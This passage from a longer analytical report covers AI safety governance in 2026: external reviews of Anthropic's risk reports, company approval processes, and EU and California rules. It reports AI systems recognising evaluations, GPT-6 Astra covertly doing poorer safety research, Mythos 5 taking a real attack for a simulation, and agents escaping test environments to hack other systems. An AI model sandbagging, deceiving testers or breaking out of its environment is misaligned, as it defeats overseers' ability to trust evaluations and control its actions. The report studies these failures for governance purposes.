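METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer and to state that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements. It therefore removed two wording issues, one significant and one minor, from its updated review. METR kept the issues about the coarse answers and the missing discussion of faster research, because fixing them would have required new evidence and a new argument.

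A similar difficulty arose in June with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human engineers and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". The results were also consistent with many other conclusions, because the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities.

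### Stronger models and a missing safeguard

Anthropic had published another assessment in April, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and corrected it three days later. One correction clarified that the company had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system to look for weaknesses, so the evidence covers considerably less than a test of the whole system would. Anthropic did publish a list of its changes. Redwood Research questioned a more basic step, Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent bad aims in the model. The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the assessment.

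The company's next full Risk Report came out in August, ran to 186 pages and covered events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because even its best task-based tests could no longer measure the strongest models.

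According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of suspicious conversations.

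Anthropic had therefore assessed this risk in February without knowing that one of its safeguards was missing for tens of thousands of people. The Nimrod's safety case had similarly relied on a fire extinguisher that did not exist, although Anthropic found its own mistake and published it. METR could not have caught the mistake in the spring, because it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its favourable review of another section gave no assurance about them.

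METR later reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no further access to the underlying evidence. METR had much more access for its review of the section on automated research.

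### Slightly less than two

Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research before the August report, in a policy in force from July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the new threshold as met when AI has plausibly made overall progress in AI capabilities twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. A threshold based on speed addresses METR's complaint in May that research could accelerate without full automation, though the complaint may not have prompted the change.

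It also changed the question from whether AI could replace researchers to how much AI had sped up research, and the estimate was close to the threshold of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

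Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it was not false. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, and in the private version Anthropic acknowledged that it might already have passed the threshold. It left this doubt out of the public version, and readers of "not yet" would not have suspected it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings to mean that it already had.

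Outsiders cannot easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, the public had to take METR's word for what most of the evidence showed. The evidence was much richer in November than it had been in May, but in May anyone could see that the argument was weak.

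### Models that recognise a test

METR raised the problem of test recognition in its reviews of both sabotage reports, and by August Anthropic listed it among the limitations of its own assessment. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

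Models do not always write such suspicions down. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and found that in about 29% of transcripts it suspected it was being tested without mentioning the suspicion in its reasoning. The two percentages come from different tests and measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

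A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. One model has dangerous aims, behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and misbehaves half the time otherwise. A second, safe model always behaves well. Each model takes thirty tests.

| Share of tests in which the model suspects a test | Chance that the dangerous model gets through all thirty | Belief that a model with a clean record is safe, starting from even odds |
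|---|---|---|
| 29% | About 2 in a million | Over 99.99% |
| 96% | 55% | 65% |

At 96%, thirty clean results would barely improve on a guess. Real models are less simple than this, because a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and may behave no differently either way. The institute's figure is a reason to want evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test, before anyone treats good test results as proof of good behaviour. It is no reason to think that the model has bad aims, since a well-meaning model will also notice that a scenario looks staged.

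A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress quoted the company's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real. The model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that expects to be tested everywhere may do real damage because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

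The same letter gives a reason to be careful with METR's argument from uneventful use. The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, just after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and eight days after the August report's cut-off date. An absence of known incidents is good evidence only if somebody has been looking for them. METR made this point itself in 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and to share the records with reviewers.

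### Poor work that the model does not mention

Sandbagging on a test distorts the evidence about one model's abilities, but a model that secretly does poor safety research can also distort the evidence about other models and safeguards, because developers now give much of that research to AI. In both of its sabotage reports, Anthropic had listed this danger, which it called diffuse sandbagging, as one way a disaster could happen.

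In November 2026, OpenAI described something similar in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Its responses did not disclose that it was doing less. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

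The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so this is not evidence that the model was protecting itself or pursuing its own plan. But the motive matters little for a safety case. If a model is asked to look for flaws in a new safeguard and finds five when full effort would have found eight, the developer fixes the five and records the search as complete. An open refusal would at least leave a visible gap in the evidence that somebody could fill.

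The developer can detect such a loss only if it knows how well the model can do on comparable work. OpenAI could make that comparison because it gave the model similar tasks under different labels, but many pieces of safety research have no comparable task.

This also affects how much weight to give Claude's review of the misalignment assessment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). A person can check any flaw Claude points out, so it doesn't matter who noticed it. A review that finds no flaws is much weaker evidence, because the assessment is about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

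## Who writes, challenges and approves safety claims inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

METR can dispute Anthropic's reasoning but cannot hold back a model's release. People inside the company make that decision, and Anthropic sets out their roles in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect.

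### One claim and the people who handle it

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Under version 3.4, Anthropic measures this by how quickly AI capabilities improve, not by how productive its researchers are. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would have to bring two years of gains, which is 81-fold.

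The company's specialists assess the risk and draft the report. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually also consult trusted outsiders. The draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The colleagues' criticism goes with it, whether or not the specialists have acted on it. This rule is useful because at NASA, less of the engineers' doubt about Columbia got through each time the analysis moved up a level.

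The chief executive and the officer are the risk owners because they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Version 3.4 has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. The directors and trustees also receive the internal criticism, but they normally learn of the decision after it has been made.

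The one exception applies if Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high, but that it can continue because its competitors' models would create most of that risk anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. The company must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

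The extra approval is sensible, because every company can make this argument at the same time and cite the others as its reason to continue. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, so the officer would probably decide whether the argument's role was "major", and therefore whether their own decision needed higher approval.

This process happens every three to six months, when Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, and many decisions fall in between. When the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such internal decisions still seem reasonable. This is useful, but by then staff may have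 been using the model for months.

### What an employee can do about a bad argument

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and everyone with ordinary clearance receives a lightly redacted one. Before July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to get the full version. Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. It relies on the employees who see the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusion. In August, those employees could compare the public claim about doubling with the private estimate.

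Employees who suspect that the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A board member must receive any complaint about the officer. The company must investigate and keep a record. Every quarter it tells the board about all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but can choose whether to tell the public.

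Anthropic also promises to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In early 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are uneasy but not sure enough to accuse anyone.

These channels work less well for an employee who thinks the company followed every step but still reached a poorly supported conclusion. A researcher might believe, for example, that a survey of sixteen colleagues is poor evidence that a model cannot replace them. Anthropic's policy promises candour, so the researcher could complain that the report is not candid, but whoever receives the complaint may treat it as an ordinary scientific disagreement. Internal feedback on the draft is probably the better route, because it reaches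 the executives, the board and the trust even if nobody has broken a rule.

### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic is working towards making outside review a normal practice, but it requires a full review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require review. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report.

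When Anthropic concluded in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace, this therefore meant, in effect, that outside review was not compulsory unless the trust asked for it. METR still reviewed parts of the report. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do so by concluding that the pace had not doubled, which is the judgement that most needs outside review. Google DeepMind's rule on when it must write a safety case has the same weakness.

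Anthropic can also change the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Version 3.4, which took effect a week before the August report's cut-off date, clarified what counts as doubling the pace of progress. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI tools only restored the old speed, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise.

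The company reasonably explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration, not steady progress. It also published the change and the reason for it. But the two people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold also propose where to set it, so a careful reader has to check the changelog as well as the report.

Anthropic's rules say that reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the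 company. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve its choice.

The timing is weaker, because the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report by the time reviewers comment on it. A reviewer who finds a serious error has to persuade them to reverse a decision, which is harder than persuading them not to make it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

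About once a year, Anthropic also commissions outsiders to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own first year under the policy shows what such a check might miss. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

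Anthropic judged that both lapses, the late tests and the missing techniques, posed minimal risk. Anyone could find the late tests by checking dates, but finding the missing techniques takes someone who understands how to test a model. The missing techniques also matter more, because poor technique can make a dangerous model look safe. A procedural check is still worth having, since outsiders would otherwise have little way of knowing whether internal criticism reached the board. But it would not show whether the board acted on that criticism.

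### From a promise to stop to a promise to explain

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

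Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes its own plans as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and explains its view of the risks in Risk Reports.

Anthropic's goals are public but not binding. The company grades its own progress and says it will strive not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. One plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and misbehaviour by people and models. By April 2026, the company had met two goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. These achievements are easy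 to check, but they do not show that any risk has gone down.

For more capable models, Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves the choice of safeguards open. Once AI can automate research, for example, a developer should argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need controls that even its chief executive could not bypass, and it should consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Meeting this standard would give a developer something close to a proper safety case. But these are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

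Anthropic's main reason is competition. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In the most likely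 situation, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless, neither promise would require it to delay.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the rewrite by arguing that the old requirements distorted safety work. The company's records give his argument some support. The first policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a requirement for tests to establish a sixfold safety margin, because its techniques could not measure one with any confidence.

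A fixed rule can distort judgement too. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping work, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. A company can more easily be honest if it is allowed to continue. The August report is a partial test of this idea, with mixed results, because Anthropic was franker about the threshold in the private version than in the public one.

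Critics reply that no one can hold a company to account for flexible promises. Under the old policy, outsiders could point to a missing safeguard and say that Anthropic had violated its policy. Now the company can miss a goal, explain why, and still comply. It can also conclude that its models pose a high risk and continue, if it explains why the benefits justify doing so. If it relies on comparisons with competitors, it must also get the extra approval. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would be expensive, which is also when a company will most easily think of reasons to continue.

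The old commitments were less fixed than this criticism suggests. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people bypassing its safeguards. That may have been correct, but the company could change the standard whenever it liked, so the standard never bound it as a law would.

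Even so, the critics seem right that something was lost. Anthropic had to rewrite its policy in public to escape the old promise, and people noticed. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to drop particular rules, such as the three-month interval, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop. A company could let its specialists choose the tests and still agree to pause if they could not show that the model was safe enough.

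### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group's members are senior enough that others listen to them, but some may also run teams that want the model released.

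In its more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI also commits to recording why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. Barrett and colleagues had asked for much the same after reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous only because it could not rule the danger out, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe.

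The board committee has real power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, notes that the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had many other times asked for more information before a final review. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was testifying at a trial, and the campaign had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

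The table compares the three companies' arrangements. Google DeepMind's column contains little detail because the governance section of its April 2026 framework names no person or committee.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The company's own specialists | The company's own staff | The company's own researchers wrote its 2025 argument about scheming |
| Challenger | Colleagues, usually some trusted outsiders, and in some cases formal external reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group and outside testers | Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro |
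| Approver | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal council approved the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Power to stop a release | The chief executive and the officer, or the board or trust if the report relies heavily on marginal risk | The leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee | The framework does not say who holds it |

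At each company, the people who build the model also write the first account of its risks, which is reasonable because they know the model best. The companies differ more in how they handle disagreement. Anthropic has published the most detail about where criticism goes, and the evidence that a board has used its power to intervene is clearest for OpenAI.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

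OpenAI's rule about critical models affected its work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It also slowed the development and release of a new model, Astra, because it thought the model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

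By 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough to proceed. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached the critical level but judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It also called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test inspired by the break-in at Hugging Face, testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

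Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

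A substantive assessment should be able to stop a launch. OpenAI had a product and a planned launch month, but the launch did not happen after tests went badly. A safety argument can also go out of date quickly, since one version of Astra did very well on alignment tests and the next did poorly. OpenAI would have made a serious mistake if it had assumed that the earlier results still held, as Google DeepMind did when it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro.

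It is harder to tell from the decision how OpenAI would behave under more pressure. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so giving up GPT-6.1 probably delayed the company by only a few weeks. It is also unclear whether any written rule required the decision. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, and they mainly concern what a model can do, whereas Jain's objections were about how the model tended to behave. The company seems to have relied largely on judgement, which supports Karnofsky's view that good decisions do not always need a fixed rule. It also supports his critics, because a company that stops voluntarily can decide differently next time.

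*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection would apply just as much if OpenAI had released the model. The company chose the tests, set the standard for passing them, interpreted the results and stood to profit from a launch. It is encouraging that OpenAI decided against its short-term interest this time, but outsiders learn about decisions that went the other way only if the company tells them or something goes wrong.

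OpenAI was also starting to ask for safety arguments earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI said that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI developers for waiting until a model was finished before making the safety argument, and these guidelines at least move that argument into training.

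On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, it described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

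EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's statement that a halt order cuts off a research model in 35 seconds or less. This kind of claim is useful in a safety argument because someone could disprove it by timing a shutdown. But it covers only the last step, since the 35 seconds start after a person or monitoring program has noticed the problem and given the order. Barrett and colleagues had estimated that an earlier step, detecting a new kind of attack, would be the weakest part of an emergency plan.

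Employees can flag incidents that they think the company should disclose, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This is awkward because the group also recommends the safeguards, so an incident in which those safeguards failed may reflect badly on its own advice.

### Taking risks, overseeing them and checking both

Banks try to avoid this kind of conflict by separating three jobs. Traders take risks to make money. Risk managers set limits on trading and monitor whether traders stay within them. Internal auditors check both groups' work and report to the board, so the managers they audit cannot quietly suppress their findings. The auditors are employees and can see confidential records, but they don't trade or set limits, so they have no decisions of their own to defend.

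An AI company could divide the work in the same way. The teams that train and sell models would take the risks. A safety team would decide which tests and safeguards a model needs and track the results. Internal auditors would check whether the company follows its safety documents and whether doing so reduces the risk.

The gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons shows why internal auditing matters. The people assessing the risk had no obvious reason to doubt that the filters were on for contractors too. An internal auditor could have found the problem without knowing any biology, by listing every group with access to the models, sending a harmless test request from an account in each group, and checking whether the filter responded.

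Anthropic's policy only partly separates overseeing risks from deciding which ones to take. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees risks and also helps to make those decisions. The officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them, makes sure that the company carries them out, and receives complaints that it has not. The alternative recipients for complaints, the trust's power to request an outside review, and the yearly procedural check provide some protection. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but the policy does not specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers must be independent of the officer. Reviews by the officer's own staff would be useful self-criticism, but they would not be an internal audit.

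At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is closest to a bank's risk managers, and internal auditors would report to a body like the board's Safety and Security Committee. A board committee without its own auditors depends largely on what executives choose to show it. The Safety and Security Committee, led by Kolter, dealt with this by asking for more data, which works if its members know what to ask for.

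An organisation chart will not show whether a developer has really separated these jobs. Its answers to a few questions would be more informative:

1. Who can stop a release, and would that person lose money or standing by doing so?
2. When did the safety team last overrule the people building a model, and what happened afterwards?
3. Do internal auditors report to the board, and can the executives they examine dismiss them or cut their budget?
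4. Has anyone checked that each safeguard in the safety argument was running, for every group of users?
5. Does the board read the critics' own words, or a summary by the people they criticised?

A company should be able to answer with dates and examples. For instance, OpenAI could answer the second question by citing GPT-6.1 Astra, if it explained who wanted to release the model and who objected.

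Internal audit can also become paperwork, as Cullen's witnesses said of safety auditing on the railways. An auditor at an AI company could easily spend a year confirming that every risk report had the right signatures. To judge whether the executives should have signed, the auditor would need the skill to rerun a test, the authority to see the raw results, and enough independence to tell the board that a model it was counting on was not ready.

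## What the law asks of safety documents, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. Since 2025, the European Union and California have required some safety documents from the largest AI developers, and New York will do so from January 2027.

A law can require a company to publish a safety document, follow it, and tell the truth in it. It can also require the document's argument to be sound, but that is much harder to enforce. METR's main objection to Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees was about soundness. Anthropic had published the report and got nearly all of its facts right, but the facts did not support the conclusion.

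### Europe: why is the risk acceptable?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping human control. Developers can show they comply by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is optional, but signatories get a lighter administrative burden, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

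Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act, so the regulator can still decide that a company completed all the paperwork but managed its risks badly.

A signatory first writes a framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, it must define measurable levels, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's ability and for safeguards that someone bypasses or switches off. Switched-off safeguards are a realistic worry, since Anthropic's weapons filters were off for its contractors for about a year.

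Before selling a model, the company writes a Model Report, which is close to a safety case, though not called one. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. In the governance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI promises to record such conditions, and its promise closely matches the wording of this requirement.

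The European Commission's AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report includes at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. The samples are chosen at random, so the company cannot pick flattering ones. If Larkfield's model were large enough for the Act to cover it, an official who read five questions from its multiple-choice quiz would see that they had little to do with breaking into a network.

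So the Code does require an argument, and it gives someone outside the company enough material to judge it. But the company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk, and it may express its risk estimate in a word such as "moderate". The AI Office also doesn't approve anything in advance, whereas a nuclear regulator reads the safety case before it grants a licence. The company must submit its report by the day the model goes on the market, but the office can let a company acting in good faith submit it up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with the main justification.

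Much therefore depends on who reads the reports. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, which would allow at least six or seven officials per company. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is covered, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. There would then be less than one official per model. Leveson made the same complaint about American offshore inspectors, and it applies to any regime that relies on the regulator to challenge companies' safety arguments.

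### Named roles and outside testers

The Code divides responsibility for risk much as banks do. Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, who must not run those activities, monitors how the company manages the risks. A board committee or similar body oversees both, and someone, such as the head of internal audit, must assure it that the arrangements are adequate. A company organised this way is presumed to have met its duty under the Code, though it can organise itself differently.

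This rule would fix some of the weaknesses in the companies' own policies. A framework that names no person or committee, like the one Google DeepMind published in April 2026, would not satisfy it by itself, though the company may have given the AI Office more detail. The rule does less about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps to write, interpret and apply the same policy. The Code bars the monitoring executive from running research or products, but not from combining these policy duties.

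Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. A company could easily respond with a page about its values, but some of the Code's suggested indicators are more demanding because a company can fail to meet them. One is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, and another is that the company acts appropriately on internal reports. These indicators are only examples, however, so a company can choose easier ones.

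The Code generally requires independent outsiders to test a new model. They need relevant expertise and adequate access, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most tests. But the Code doesn't require them to review the company's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. An evaluator could test hacking ability very well without seeing how the company uses the score in that argument.

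A company can go without outside testers in two cases. It is exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It is also exempt if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For this second exemption, the new model must score no higher on light capability tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no difference in behaviour that could materially raise it. This exemption is more worrying because a new version can be no more capable than the last and still behave worse, and a company that tests too little to notice could still qualify. OpenAI discovered only through testing that GPT-6.1 Astra was unacceptably deceptive.

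### The Commission's first investigations

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That month, The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

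On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had already asked how the two companies contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research.

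If those lawyers are right, much of the Code has a weak legal basis. It calls for risk management throughout a model's life, including development before release, but an optional code cannot extend the law behind it. Europe would then enforce safety arguments only from release onwards, the narrow approach that Feakins and colleagues criticised in AI safety cases.

The investigations would also show whether anyone uses the reports. Officials could check whether each company had listed a model escaping from a test as a risk, what it thought would prevent an escape, and whether it revised its justification afterwards. The Code treats a serious incident or a near miss as a possible reason to update the Model Report, so a company would find it hard to defend leaving its report unchanged after its model broke into another company's computers.

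### California: follow what you wrote

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. Most of it concerns developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of models it uses internally. With every new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved.

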